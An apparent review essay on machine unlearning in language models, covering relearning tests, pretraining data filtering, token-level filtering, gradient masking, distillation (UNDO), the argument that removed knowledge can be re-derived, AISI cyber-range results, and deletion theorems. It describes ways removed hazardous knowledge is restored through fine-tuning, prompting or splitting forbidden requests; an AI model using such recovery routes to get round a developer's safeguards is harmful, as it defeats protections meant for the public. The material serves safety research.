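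Their other main experiment is more convincing. They fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models given more good examples in the first stage started out better but got worse faster in the second. After the steep drop, the decline levelled off, as one would expect if the model had returned close to its pretrained behaviour. The drop was steeper in larger models (the comparison used 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights) and in models with more pretraining data. A model with 72 billion weights showed the same pattern. So did models trained on the bad examples first and the good ones second, which suggests that the effect is not specific to safety.

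All of these experiments measured the tone or safety of a model's replies, and none tested the removal of a fact. They support the view that light fine-tuning leaves the results of pretraining mostly in place. This is relevant to suppression, but much less so to methods that change the weights more deeply. Ji and colleagues discuss cleaning the pretraining data as one remedy, which changes the large dataset itself instead of adding a small one to oppose it, but they acknowledge that this is expensive.

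## The argument that removal is possible and current methods fall short

Most of the evidence that removal is possible comes from cleaning the pretraining data, which Ji and colleagues consider expensive. People who hold this view accept that unlearning has mostly failed, but they blame the methods. Nearly all of those methods briefly fine-tune a finished network, which leaves most of what pretraining built in place. Deeb and Roger hold this view, even though their retraining test recovered most of the knowledge that several methods had apparently removed. Roger does not think that removing information from weights is impossible, and he has suggested several ways to try. A developer could train the model on documents full of false claims about a hazardous subject, so that it cannot distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Interpretability research, which studies how networks work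 internally, might find a way to reverse memorisation. Or the developer could filter the pretraining data, so that the model never learns the subject.

Filtering shows what kinds of network can exist, although it isn't strictly unlearning, since it doesn't change a trained model.

### The existence argument

Suppose a developer trains a network of the same size and design as the original from scratch on everything except F, and the result has all the abilities in R but lacks F. Then at least one setting of the weights has R without F, so the way networks store knowledge can't make such a setting impossible. If the developer can't reach it from the original weights, the obstacle is the resources needed to get there.

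Compression does not weaken this argument. As in the chain-rule example, a network trained on R holds whatever F and R share, but nothing in that training leads it to store the part of F that R doesn't supply.

Even if the argument holds, F could come back later. The argument's premise also needs testing, because the retained text may supply so much of F that the network learns it anyway, or the developer may have to discard so much text to keep F out that the network also loses part of R.

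### Training without the hazardous text

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the premise on knowledge related to biological threats. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 500 billion tokens of general web text followed by 50 billion tokens that included more instructional and specialist material.

To build the filter, they had another language model extract technical terms from the research papers that accompany WMDP's biology questions. They then flagged every document containing two or more of them. Their strong filter discarded all the flagged documents, which made up 8.42% of the documents in the first phase of training and 9.36% in the second. A weaker version passed the flagged documents from the second phase to a small classifier and discarded only those it labeled hazardous, which made up 4.96% of that phase's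 documents. Even the combination of filters that used the most compute added only 0.83% to the training compute.

Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, so O'Brien and colleagues used two harder versions. The first left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The score fell from 43.0% for the unfiltered model to 35.4% with the strong filter, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. In the second, the model never saw the options side by side, and its answer was the option it gave the highest probability. The score fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than chance. The average over four general benchmarks fell from 56.1% to 55.5% with the strong filter and rose to 57.9% with the weaker one.

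The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the biology papers over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best defences added after pretraining. One of those defences was circuit breaking, which trains a model so that its internal activations on hazardous text point away from their original directions.

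O'Brien and colleagues also ran a milder test that is more informative about removal. They trained the models further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, which teach almost nothing about biological threats, so any such knowledge that returns must already have been in the weights. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working under this training, while the filtered models' scores stayed the same.

The filtered models could still use hazardous information that someone else supplied. On a set of 1,000 new questions, they did well when the prompt included the abstract of the paper that contained the answer. This fits the existence argument, because the ability to read and reason about biology belongs to R, and the filter had kept out only particular facts. But it also means that filtering gives less protection when a model can search the web. Circuit breaking did make the models worse at using supplied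 text, but none of the defences, alone or combined, withstood further training together with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried something close to Roger's idea of teaching false facts. They had a language model rewrite the biology papers with errors, subtle in one version and obvious in another, and mixed the rewritten papers into the second phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers suspect that the models still learned enough about the style of the subject from the false papers to make better guesses.

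Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on tendencies. Other researchers who filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that scientific facts are precise and come from a small share of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be rude or to go along with a harmful request.

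### Filtering token by token

Discarding whole documents wastes useful text. An article on growing vegetables in water may contain a single clause about *E. coli*, and a document-level filter must either drop the entire article or let the clause through. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, too few to show dangerous abilities, so the researchers tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

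To label each token, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activations down into interpretable features, and identified about 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, and could then extend the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. Running this process on the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so they used the labels to train a small classifier that labelled the rest. During pretraining, they could either keep a medical token in the input without training the model to predict it, or replace the token with a placeholder.

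Replacing the tokens had a larger effect than filtering documents. Rathi and Radford measured the loss of compute efficiency, meaning how many times less compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the model with 1.8 billion weights, the loss was more than 7,000-fold with token replacement and about 30-fold with document filtering. Under the training recipe they followed, compute grows with the square of model size, so the model trained with replaced tokens was about as good at medical text as an unfiltered one with about 20 million weights. The smallest model they trained was three times that size, so the 7,000 presumably comes from extending a fitted line and is not precise.

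The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. The loss of efficiency grew with model size, because unfiltered models improved at medicine faster than filtered ones. Using models with 521 million weights, Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering, varying the share of tokens removed between 3% and 50%. When both methods reduced medical performance equally, token filtering reduced biology performance less. At the largest model size, token filtering slightly reduced biology scores and had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine.

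Some researchers worry that a model must know about a danger to refuse to help with it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to decline medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with placeholders declined medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other questions notably more often. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

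### How fast a network learns what it never knew

If a network trained on filtered data never learned F, the speed at which it later learns F is a baseline for networks that don't contain F. A network that has undergone unlearning and then learns F much faster than this probably still held some of it. If it learns F at the same speed, further training gives no evidence that any of F remained.

The baseline varies widely with the test. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medicine out of the training data for a model with about 1 billion weights and then trained it on medical research papers. The model matched the unfiltered model's loss on such papers after only 0.10 million tokens, while the models in *Deep Ignorance* resisted relearning for hundreds of millions. The gap probably arises partly because loss on research papers falls as soon as a model picks up their vocabulary and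 style, whereas answering factual questions requires knowing the facts.

On this kind of test, document filtering does little better than unlearning. Both studies compared it with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a standard method that fine-tunes a finished model so that its activations on forget-set text move toward a random direction. At 1.8 billion weights, Rathi and Radford's document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens to recover as their RMU model, while their token-removal model needed 13 times as many. When Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU on top of filtering, the number of tokens needed rose only from 0.10 million to 0.15 million.

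Glarou and Jaggi's own method adds to filtering. Every 50 steps of pretraining, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the medical documents that the filter had removed, which made the model worse at predicting them. At 1 billion weights, the resulting model needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as a model trained with filtering alone. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether the extra steps erased medical knowledge that had slipped past the filter or made medicine harder to learn. If they only made it harder to learn, the method protects a released model without removing any more of its medical knowledge.

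*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the cleanest evidence that filtering can be selective. Its models were trained on protein sequences instead of text, with viral proteins left out. Filtering hurt performance on viral proteins more as model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion weights, while the loss on other proteins barely changed. For predicting the effects of mutations, enlarging a filtered model brought 99% of the usual improvement on non-viral proteins but only 36% on viral ones.

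Restoring the lost ability in the largest model still cost less than $80 in computing. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone with suitable training data could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Getting such data may be the main obstacle in some fields. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy. Viral protein sequences, however, are mostly public.

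Fast relearning doesn't count against the argument that removal is possible, since a student can learn chemistry in a week without having known it beforehand. But it does mean that successful removal gives limited protection to a developer who publishes a model's weights.

### Confining a subject to chosen weights

Filters make mistakes, and a capable model may need very little text to learn from. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents. When they deliberately added errors to their own labels, even a small increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively, but this also removes more harmless text. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

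Another approach keeps the hazardous text and controls where the network stores what it learns from it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced the general technique, and Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. Before training, the developer reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons in each layer for the unwanted subject. The training data then falls into three groups:

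- Text that a classifier labels as unwanted passes through the whole network. Training computes the usual gradients, which give the direction in which to adjust each weight, but sets them to zero for all weights outside the reserved part. Only the reserved weights learn from this text.
- For some of the text labelled as safe, training sets the reserved weights to zero while the network makes its predictions. The other weights learn to manage without them.
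- All remaining text trains the whole network in the normal way.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

Masking thus pushes training toward a program for R with a detachable supplement for F. This structure makes clean removal easy, and the network still learns from all the data.

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. They compared masking with two data filters. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, while the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, the masked model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Its final loss on the neighbouring sciences was between those of the two filtered models, so it kept some knowledge of chemistry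 and medicine that the strict filter removed. Masking took about 5% more compute than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

The masked model also relearned slowly. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to return to the level of an unfiltered model, the same as the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million and the RMU model 13 million. The masked model may have resisted relearning partly because it was slightly weaker overall. In the later stages, it relearned at about the same pace as a weakly filtered model that the researchers had stopped training early to match the masked model's general performance.

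Masking is much less sensitive to labelling errors than filtering. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked into the rest of the network. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

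The likely reason is that specialisation reinforces itself. Once the reserved weights begin to handle Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly adjusts those same weights, as the researchers confirmed by measuring the gradients. Leakage also fell as the model grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. Spanish stories are easy to tell from English ones, though, while hazardous virology is much closer to the virology a developer wants to keep.

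### Distilling an unlearned model

Filtering and masking do not help a developer who has already trained a model on everything. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, by Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), addresses this case. It reports the oracle experiment, in which the copy of the original model quickly relearned the forbidden capability but the randomly initialised student did not.

The difference comes from how imitation training works. Once the copy's outputs match the teacher's, the error is close to zero and so are the gradients. Training then leaves in place any old structure that no longer affects the copy's outputs. A student that starts from random weights has no such structure, and training it to match the teacher's outputs is unlikely to create any.

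Anyone who has an oracle doesn't need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues replaced it with a model that had been through ordinary unlearning. This teacher still held the capability in its weights but no longer showed it. They trained a fresh student on the teacher's outputs and found that it relearned the capability much more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. They tested this by removing Korean from a bilingual model with 100 million weights, and multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

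A student's robustness depends partly on how well its teacher has unlearned. With one unlearning method, the arithmetic teacher kept 80% accuracy on addition and subtraction, the skills it was meant to retain, and scored 1.3% on multiplication and division, the skills it was meant to lose. The teacher produced with RMU scored 62% and 6.8%, and its student was less robust.

Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues looked for something in between. Their method, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation. If θ stands for the weights of the unlearned model and N for a set of random initial weights, the damaged model is

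(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where α sets how much of the old network to wipe out and β sets the scale of the noise. With α at 0, nothing changes. With both at 1, the student starts from scratch. The researchers then trained the damaged network on the teacher's outputs until it regained at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retained task, or until they had used all the training data once.

More damage gave more robustness but took more compute to repair. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with compute, and even α = 0.2 helped noticeably. Arithmetic needed an α of about 0.55 or more. The amount of noise mattered much less than α, and shrinking the weights without adding noise could also work. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and needing labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

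These results show that a developer can turn a network that has F into one that behaves like a network trained without it. But UNDO saves only a modest amount of work, at most 40% of the compute needed to retrain, much as one would expect from the bitter-lessons post.

The method did less well on hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied a mild version, with α at 0.25, to Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about 2 billion weights. It slowed relearning on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, but lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, by an average of 4.88%. Other methods had a similar trade-off. The researchers blame too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the model was originally trained on. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that a full repair would restore the lost knowledge at this scale.

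### What happens to neighbouring subjects

The existence argument requires a network that keeps all of R, and none of the language models described here quite does. Glarou and Jaggi measured their models' loss on correct answers in several subjects, using models with about 1 billion weights. Document filtering raised the loss by 1.27 for medicine, 0.44 for biology and 0.03 for general subjects. Token filtering raised it by 3.04, 1.01 and 0.12. With both methods, the increase for biology was about a third of the increase for medicine.

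A defender of the argument can blame the damage on the filter, which in the first case removed a fifth of all training tokens, many of them presumably about biology. A critic can reply that biology and medicine share content, so no filter could separate them completely. The experiments do not settle this, because none compares a perfect filter with an imperfect one in the same closely related fields. Token filtering and masking both improve the trade-off over cruder filters, which suggests that imprecise filtering causes at least some of the damage. The protein models lost almost nothing outside the viral domain, so the damage also depends on how much two subjects have in common.

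Discarded text may also have been useful in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large models with enough training benefit even from text that developers normally discard as low-quality. That study did not cover hazardous text, but it gives some reason to doubt that a developer can discard 8% of the documents without making the model less capable.

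In some fields, useful and dangerous knowledge may be nearly the same. Medicine and biology at least have separate textbooks, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as a case where nobody yet knows how well filtering can work.

### Size, timing and expense

All of these experiments used small models by current standards. The largest had 6.9 billion weights, and the masking experiments stopped at 254 million. Removal mostly worked better in larger models. Filtering had a larger effect in larger models of both text and proteins, and masking leaked less as models grew. But these trends cover a limited range of sizes, and Rathi and Radford warn that they could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages that slip through the filter, or from a few examples in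 a prompt.

The evidence on how model size affects relearning is mixed. Rathi and Radford found that larger filtered models needed less further training, as a share of their pretraining, to catch up with unfiltered ones, while Maiwald and colleagues found that their larger protein models needed more. The results may differ partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained all their models on the same number of tokens, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more data.

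The strongest methods also require the developer to decide what to remove before training begins. If the developer discovers a new hazard after training, filtering requires training another model. Masking is somewhat more flexible because a single training run produces two models, one with the reserved weights, for trusted users, and one without them, for everyone else. But it still can't remove a subject for which the developer reserved no weights.

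Researchers are still looking for a way to remove knowledge from finished models with little compute. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) examined the idea that unlearning holds up better when it moves the weights further from their original values. It found that distance is a poor guide, because random damage also moves the weights a long way. Robustness depends more on whether the changes fall on weights that are critical for the forget set and spare those that the retain set needs. A method built on this principle made models more resistant to relearning but reduced their general ability somewhat. It was still far less robust than never training on the text.

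Even a perfect filter removes only text someone recognises as hazardous. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* asks whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from harmless data that passes the filter, because language models can sometimes infer general knowledge from information scattered across their training text.

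## The argument that removed knowledge can be worked out again

A small, harmless example illustrates the worry about scattered information. Suppose a filter removes every sentence that gives the World Health Organization's founding year, but keeps an article about its fiftieth anniversary in 1998. A model trained on the remaining text can still work out the founding year by subtracting 50 from 1998. A stricter filter would remove the anniversary article too, but might miss an obituary of the organisation's first director-general that also lets the model infer the year.

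People who make this argument accept that a network can exist with no stored copy of F, but object that it gives little protection when K(F|R) is small, because F then follows from R. A model that keeps R and reasons well may work out F by itself, or a user may supply the missing step in the prompt.

Language models can work out some missing knowledge without help. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites several studies of out-of-context reasoning, in which a model combines separate pieces of information from its training that are not in the prompt. It also reports that filtering out a whole field of science seems to give durable protection, while filtering out a niche topic does not. Derivation could explain the difference, since removing a niche topic leaves more closely related material in R. Filters may also miss more of the material on a niche topic.

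### Rebuilding a concept from its parts

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues make the argument most directly in *UnUnlearning* (2024). They divide knowledge into axioms, which are basic facts, and theorems, which follow from the axioms. Their toy example has six axioms: ear, eye, tail, big, striped and gallops. An animal with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and anything big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

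Suppose a developer wants a model that cannot reason about tigers, and removes the concept perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. A user who writes that a tiger is a big striped cat has restored the concept in one sentence. Shumailov and colleagues call this ununlearning. If M is the original model, M̂ the unlearned one and X̂ a set of questions about the forbidden subject, ununlearning succeeds when

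M(X̂) ≈ M̂(prompt + X̂),

so that the unlearned model, given a suitable prompt, answers about as the original did.

A model trained from scratch without any mention of tigers would respond to that sentence in the same way. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that even exact unlearning can't stop a model from performing a forbidden task, and that a better method wouldn't help, because no method can improve on never having seen the data. In their second example, a developer removes every use of the word "bomb". A user then gives the object another name and describes its properties, and the model works out the rest if it still knows enough chemistry.

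They therefore want developers to filter what users ask and what models answer, although they expect such filters to be imperfect too. A user can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking questions. A developer could also teach the model that certain subjects are off limits, but would have to foresee the harmful uses. A malicious user may even learn from a refusal which recipes are worth pursuing.

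*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, and its two examples favour its argument because the developer has removed very little. With six axioms, six yes-or-no answers specify which ones define a tiger, so the user has to supply at most six bits. Other knowledge would require much more. A prompt that leads a model trained on R to produce F works as a program for F given R, so it can't be shorter than K(F|R), apart from a constant for the training procedure. If F is a table of a thousand measured values that no theory predicts, the user must already have most of the table to write the prompt.

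The argument is strong for concepts that recombine familiar parts, and much weaker for facts that contain a lot of information the model can't derive from what it still knows. A user may find that information elsewhere and put it in the prompt, and the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* did use hazardous information supplied this way. The model then only explains and applies the information, but that can still greatly help someone who has the right document and doesn't understand it.

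### A short derivation can take a very long time

Since K(F|R) ignores running time, time-bounded complexity adds a limit:

Kᵗ(F|R) = the length of the shortest program that outputs F from R within t steps.

Allowing more steps can only shorten the program or leave its length unchanged. With enough steps, Kᵗ(F|R) falls to K(F|R).

Factoring shows that a short program can take an impractically long time to run. Let R contain a 100-digit number that is the product of two 50-digit primes, and let F be those primes. A program of a few lines can find them by trying every possible divisor, but this could take up to 10⁵⁰ divisions. At a billion billion divisions per second, that would be about 3 × 10²⁴ years.

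If trial division is the only method available and the program has to finish within a second, it must contain nearly all of one prime, which takes about 166 bits, and divide to get the other. A program that contains only the first 35 digits of the prime, about 116 bits, has 15 digits left to find, which takes less than twelve days at a billion divisions a second. Each further digit stored makes the search ten times shorter, so information can replace computation at a fixed rate. Leonid Levin's version of time-bounded complexity includes this trade-off by adding the length of the program to the logarithm of its running time, so halving the time makes up for one extra bit.

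Fortunately for anyone who wants the primes, trial division is a poor method. The quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance devised in 1981, factors a 100-digit number in at most a few hours on a modern desktop computer, without any hint. The number contains the same information as before, and K(F|R) has hardly changed. What changed was the number of steps. (Numbers of around 600 digits, which are common in encryption, are still out of reach of published methods.)

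Stronger reasoning can help a model recover removed knowledge in both of these ways. A model that reasons longer has a larger t. As a rule of thumb, a model with 7 billion weights performs about 14 billion arithmetic operations for each token it writes, whether the token is part of its reasoning or its answer, so 10,000 tokens of reasoning involve a thousand times as much computation as a ten-token answer. A model that has learned better methods needs fewer steps. The sieve takes more space to describe than trial division, but a model that has learned it once can use it on any number.

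Neither improvement puts any information about F into the weights. A developer could remove F, confirm that the model can't answer questions about it, and find a year later that a better reasoner trained on the same R can answer them. Even the first model, with its weights unchanged, might answer them if a user gives it more time or a tool for running code. A test with short answers measures what the model can derive in very few steps, so evaluators who want to know whether F is derivable should let the model reason at length.

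The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore score at chance for two reasons. Some of the missing answers may be measured facts that reasoning cannot supply. Others may follow from textbook principles, but in more steps than a small model can work through.

### Facts that better reasoning does not supply

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) aims to isolate facts that a model has to store because it cannot derive them. Li revised the paper after first publishing it in April, and the figures here come from the revision unless stated otherwise. The benchmark has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. Some ask for the founding year of a little-known museum or university. Others name a computer scientist and ask for their field and one item connected with their work, such as a paper. Li left out questions whose answers follow from a rule. General knowledge of history might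 narrow a founding year to about 500 possibilities, but the model must have memorized the roughly 9 bits needed to pick the right one.

Li first compared accuracy with size across 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of size, by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase. Size alone accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.910).

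Li's result on release dates matters more for unlearning. Li took 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and estimated how accuracy changed over time for models of the same size. It rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the data are consistent with no improvement. Procedural skill improved much faster. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions that require a good deal of reasoning, scores at a fixed size rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, another test of factual recall, rose by only 0.03 points a month, though Li had scores for just ten models.

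Over those three years, then, developers got much more reasoning out of each weight, but did not noticeably increase the number of obscure facts it stored. Li also compared 30 pairs of models with and without extended reasoning before the answer. Reasoning raised accuracy by 2.3 points on average. It helped most with moderately obscure facts and made no difference to the most obscure, as one would expect if reasoning helps models retrieve stored facts but can't supply missing ones.

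If a developer really removes a fact of this kind from the weights, better reasoning alone should not bring it back. This is the main reason to think that derivation has limits, but the evidence is indirect. Li did not delete anything from a model. The test questions were trivia, chosen because they resist derivation, so the results cannot be used to estimate what share of hazardous knowledge resists it. The confidence interval also includes improvements of up to about 4 points a year.

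Refusals also complicate the trend, because Li counts a refusal as a failure to answer correctly and some models refuse far more often than others. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the questions in the fifth tier, while the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. Neither model is in the sample of open models, but if newer open models also refuse more often than older ones, their knowledge could have grown somewhat despite the flat trend.

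The first version of the paper had more serious faults. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis and flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, for example because several researchers might share a name. They also found that the code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper said it did not. These faults greatly affected one use of the benchmark, estimating the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Correcting them cut the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion weights to about 1.5 trillion, and Sturb and LawrenceC don't trust the lower figure either. Li replied that an AI agent had helped produce the paper, code and data in about four days, and admitted having known when posting the paper that it was premature. The revision uses a simpler score and drops 89 flawed questions.

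The finding about release dates held up much better. Sturb and LawrenceC allowed for differences between developers and model families, left out the variants that reason before answering, and tried both scoring rules. The change over time stayed close to zero in every case. However, they object to Li's broader claim to have refuted the "densing law", under which models' capability per weight doubles every few months. That law was never meant to cover recall of rare facts.

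### Biological and cyber capabilities

Hazardous capabilities combine knowledge that follows from R with knowledge that doesn't, and the proportions probably differ between fields.

In biology, much depends on specific experimental details. Researchers find by trial and error which conditions make a procedure work, and general principles often narrow the range without determining the exact value. Like Li's founding years, these details contain many bits of information that the general principles don't. A model that never saw them, or had lost them completely, would have to guess them or get them from someone else.

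Laboratory work also depends on tacit skill, such as handling delicate material or noticing early that something has gone wrong. People learn this mostly by practice and write down only part of it. Unlearning can't remove skills that the training text never contained. A model can't work out all of them from textbooks, although it can suggest what to check when an experiment fails. A novice therefore faces this obstacle whether or not the developer has removed anything from the model, while an experienced biologist already has the skills.

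Offensive cyber skill looks much easier to derive. To break into a system, an attacker has to understand how its software works, find a mistake and write code to exploit it. A programmer who repairs the same mistake needs most of the same understanding. If R includes strong programming and thorough knowledge of operating systems and networks, F may add little information, and removing every text about hacking may leave most of the skill in place. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sees the ability to carry out cyberattacks as increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy.

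The AI Security Institute's hardest test so far gives a sense of how strong that general skill has become. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the test, a simulated company network with better security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached the goal in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time. The models had no internet access, so they couldn't look anything up.

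Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the models received only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The institute had not seen this behaviour in its earlier test networks. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The derivability argument would predict this result in a field that depends mostly on general skill. But the test does not isolate the role of stored security knowledge. Both successful models presumably trained on a lot of text about attacks and defences, and the institute did not test a comparable model trained without such text. The models also started from a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security-testing tools. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably trained on much of the same material and still failed, which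 suggests that the newer models succeeded through better reasoning and persistence, but they may also know more about security.

The conditions were also easier than in a real attack. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Zorz reports that a wrongly configured router let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. These conditions make the result a poor guide to the danger to a real company, but they matter less for judging whether a model can work out an attack that nobody has described to it.

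The test involved more than derivation. The network's weaknesses depended on how the institute had set it up, so they can't have followed from R alone. The models got the missing information by trying things on the network and observing the results. If a model can do this, removal may fail even if K(F|R) is large, because the model can get the missing bits from the target. A model without any stored attack techniques might rediscover some of them in the same way, though presumably more slowly. Testing this would require training a capable model on text without security material and giving it the same network.

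### When a missing detail is still a bottleneck

The protection a missing detail gives depends on how quickly someone can test guesses. Suppose a procedure needs a setting with a million possible values, about 20 bits, and nothing in R narrows them down. A computer that can test a thousand values a second would find the right one within 17 minutes. If each test takes a day in a laboratory and shows only whether the value works, trying them all would take about 2,700 years. Experiments usually reveal more than that. If every test also showed whether the value was too high or too low, the experimenter could halve the range each time and finish in 20 days.

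The same 20 bits can therefore be trivial or practically impossible to recover. Recovery is usually fast for attacks on software, since a model can run its own tests against a copy of the program. Biological experiments are slower, need materials and people to run them, and often fail for reasons unrelated to the value being tested. This gives defenders of unlearning a good reply to the derivability argument. A long procedure works only if every essential step works, so one missing detail can block it even when the model can derive everything else. The developer could leave in the general biology that makes the other steps derivable and concentrate on removing details that R does not supply and that are slow to test.

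The reply is weaker if a user can find the missing detail in a published paper, or if another procedure achieves the same result without it. Shumailov and colleagues' argument then applies again, because the user supplies a few bits of information and the model works out the rest. Researchers would struggle to establish in public how often this would happen in a hazardous field, since a direct test would need a list of the details that a real procedure depends on.

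## What the theorems on deletion prove

A theorem about deletion doesn't require a list of hazardous details and can cover methods that nobody has tried yet, but it holds only under its assumptions. The existing theorems differ in what the developer wants to delete, what the deletion procedure may use besides the trained model, and what they assume about the model. Most concern deleting training examples and use exact or approximate retrain-equivalence as their standard.

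### How many examples a model can lose

In *Remember What You Want to Forget*, Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021) asked how many examples a developer can delete before a model gets noticeably worse. In their setting, a developer trains a model with d weights on n examples, and an adversary then chooses up to m of those examples for deletion. The deletion procedure receives the model, the chosen examples and some statistics that the developer saved during training, but not the remaining data. The deletion capacity is the largest m for which the expected loss on new data stays within 0.01 of the best achievable.

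Suppose the model is the average of 1,000 flips of a fair coin, with heads counted as 1 and tails as 0, and 500 of the flips are heads. The average is 0.5. If the adversary picks 100 heads to delete, the procedure subtracts them and divides by 900, which gives 0.444. Retraining on the remaining flips would give the same number, so the deletion is perfect, but the model now underestimates the coin's true average. Sekhari and colleagues prove that for some problems this effect limits the capacity to at most cn, for some c below 1, even if the procedure has access to all the remaining data. The limit arises because the remaining data have become unrepresentative, not because of compression.

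Most models are more complicated than an average, so deletion takes more than a subtraction. Sekhari and colleagues give a method for convex losses, which are shaped like a single bowl. The developer saves the Hessian, a d × d table of numbers describing the curvature at the bottom of the bowl. The procedure uses this table and the deleted examples to estimate where the bottom would be without those examples, moves the weights there, and adds random noise to hide the remaining error. That error shrinks with the square of m/n, so a little noise is enough.

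This gives a capacity of at least about n/d^(1/4). Methods from differential privacy, which train the model so that no small group of examples can affect it much, reach about n/d^(1/2). With a million examples and 10,000 weights, and ignoring constants, the capacities are 100,000 and 10,000.

Huang and Canonne (2023), in *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy*, studied procedures that have no saved statistics. For convex losses with bounded slope, they found a capacity of

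m ≈ nεα / √(d log(1/δ)),

up to a constant factor. The tolerated excess loss is α, while ε and δ set how closely the result must match retraining. The procedure that reaches this capacity does nothing when a request arrives. Training was already private, and the developer paid for that in accuracy at the start.

Huang and Canonne state the upper limit for every procedure without saved statistics. However, as Radić and colleagues point out, a learner could encode its whole dataset in the model, and a procedure could then decode the data and retrain. The limit is therefore better read as one on methods from differential privacy, which is how *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes it. That paper also shows that having many weights need not reduce the capacity if the developer can use more computing time for the deletion.

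The theorems of Sekhari and colleagues and of Huang and Canonne don't cover ordinary neural networks, whose loss is not convex. Saving the Hessian would also be impractical for large models, since a model with 7 billion weights would need a table of about 5 × 10¹⁹ numbers.

### When the model and the forget set are not enough

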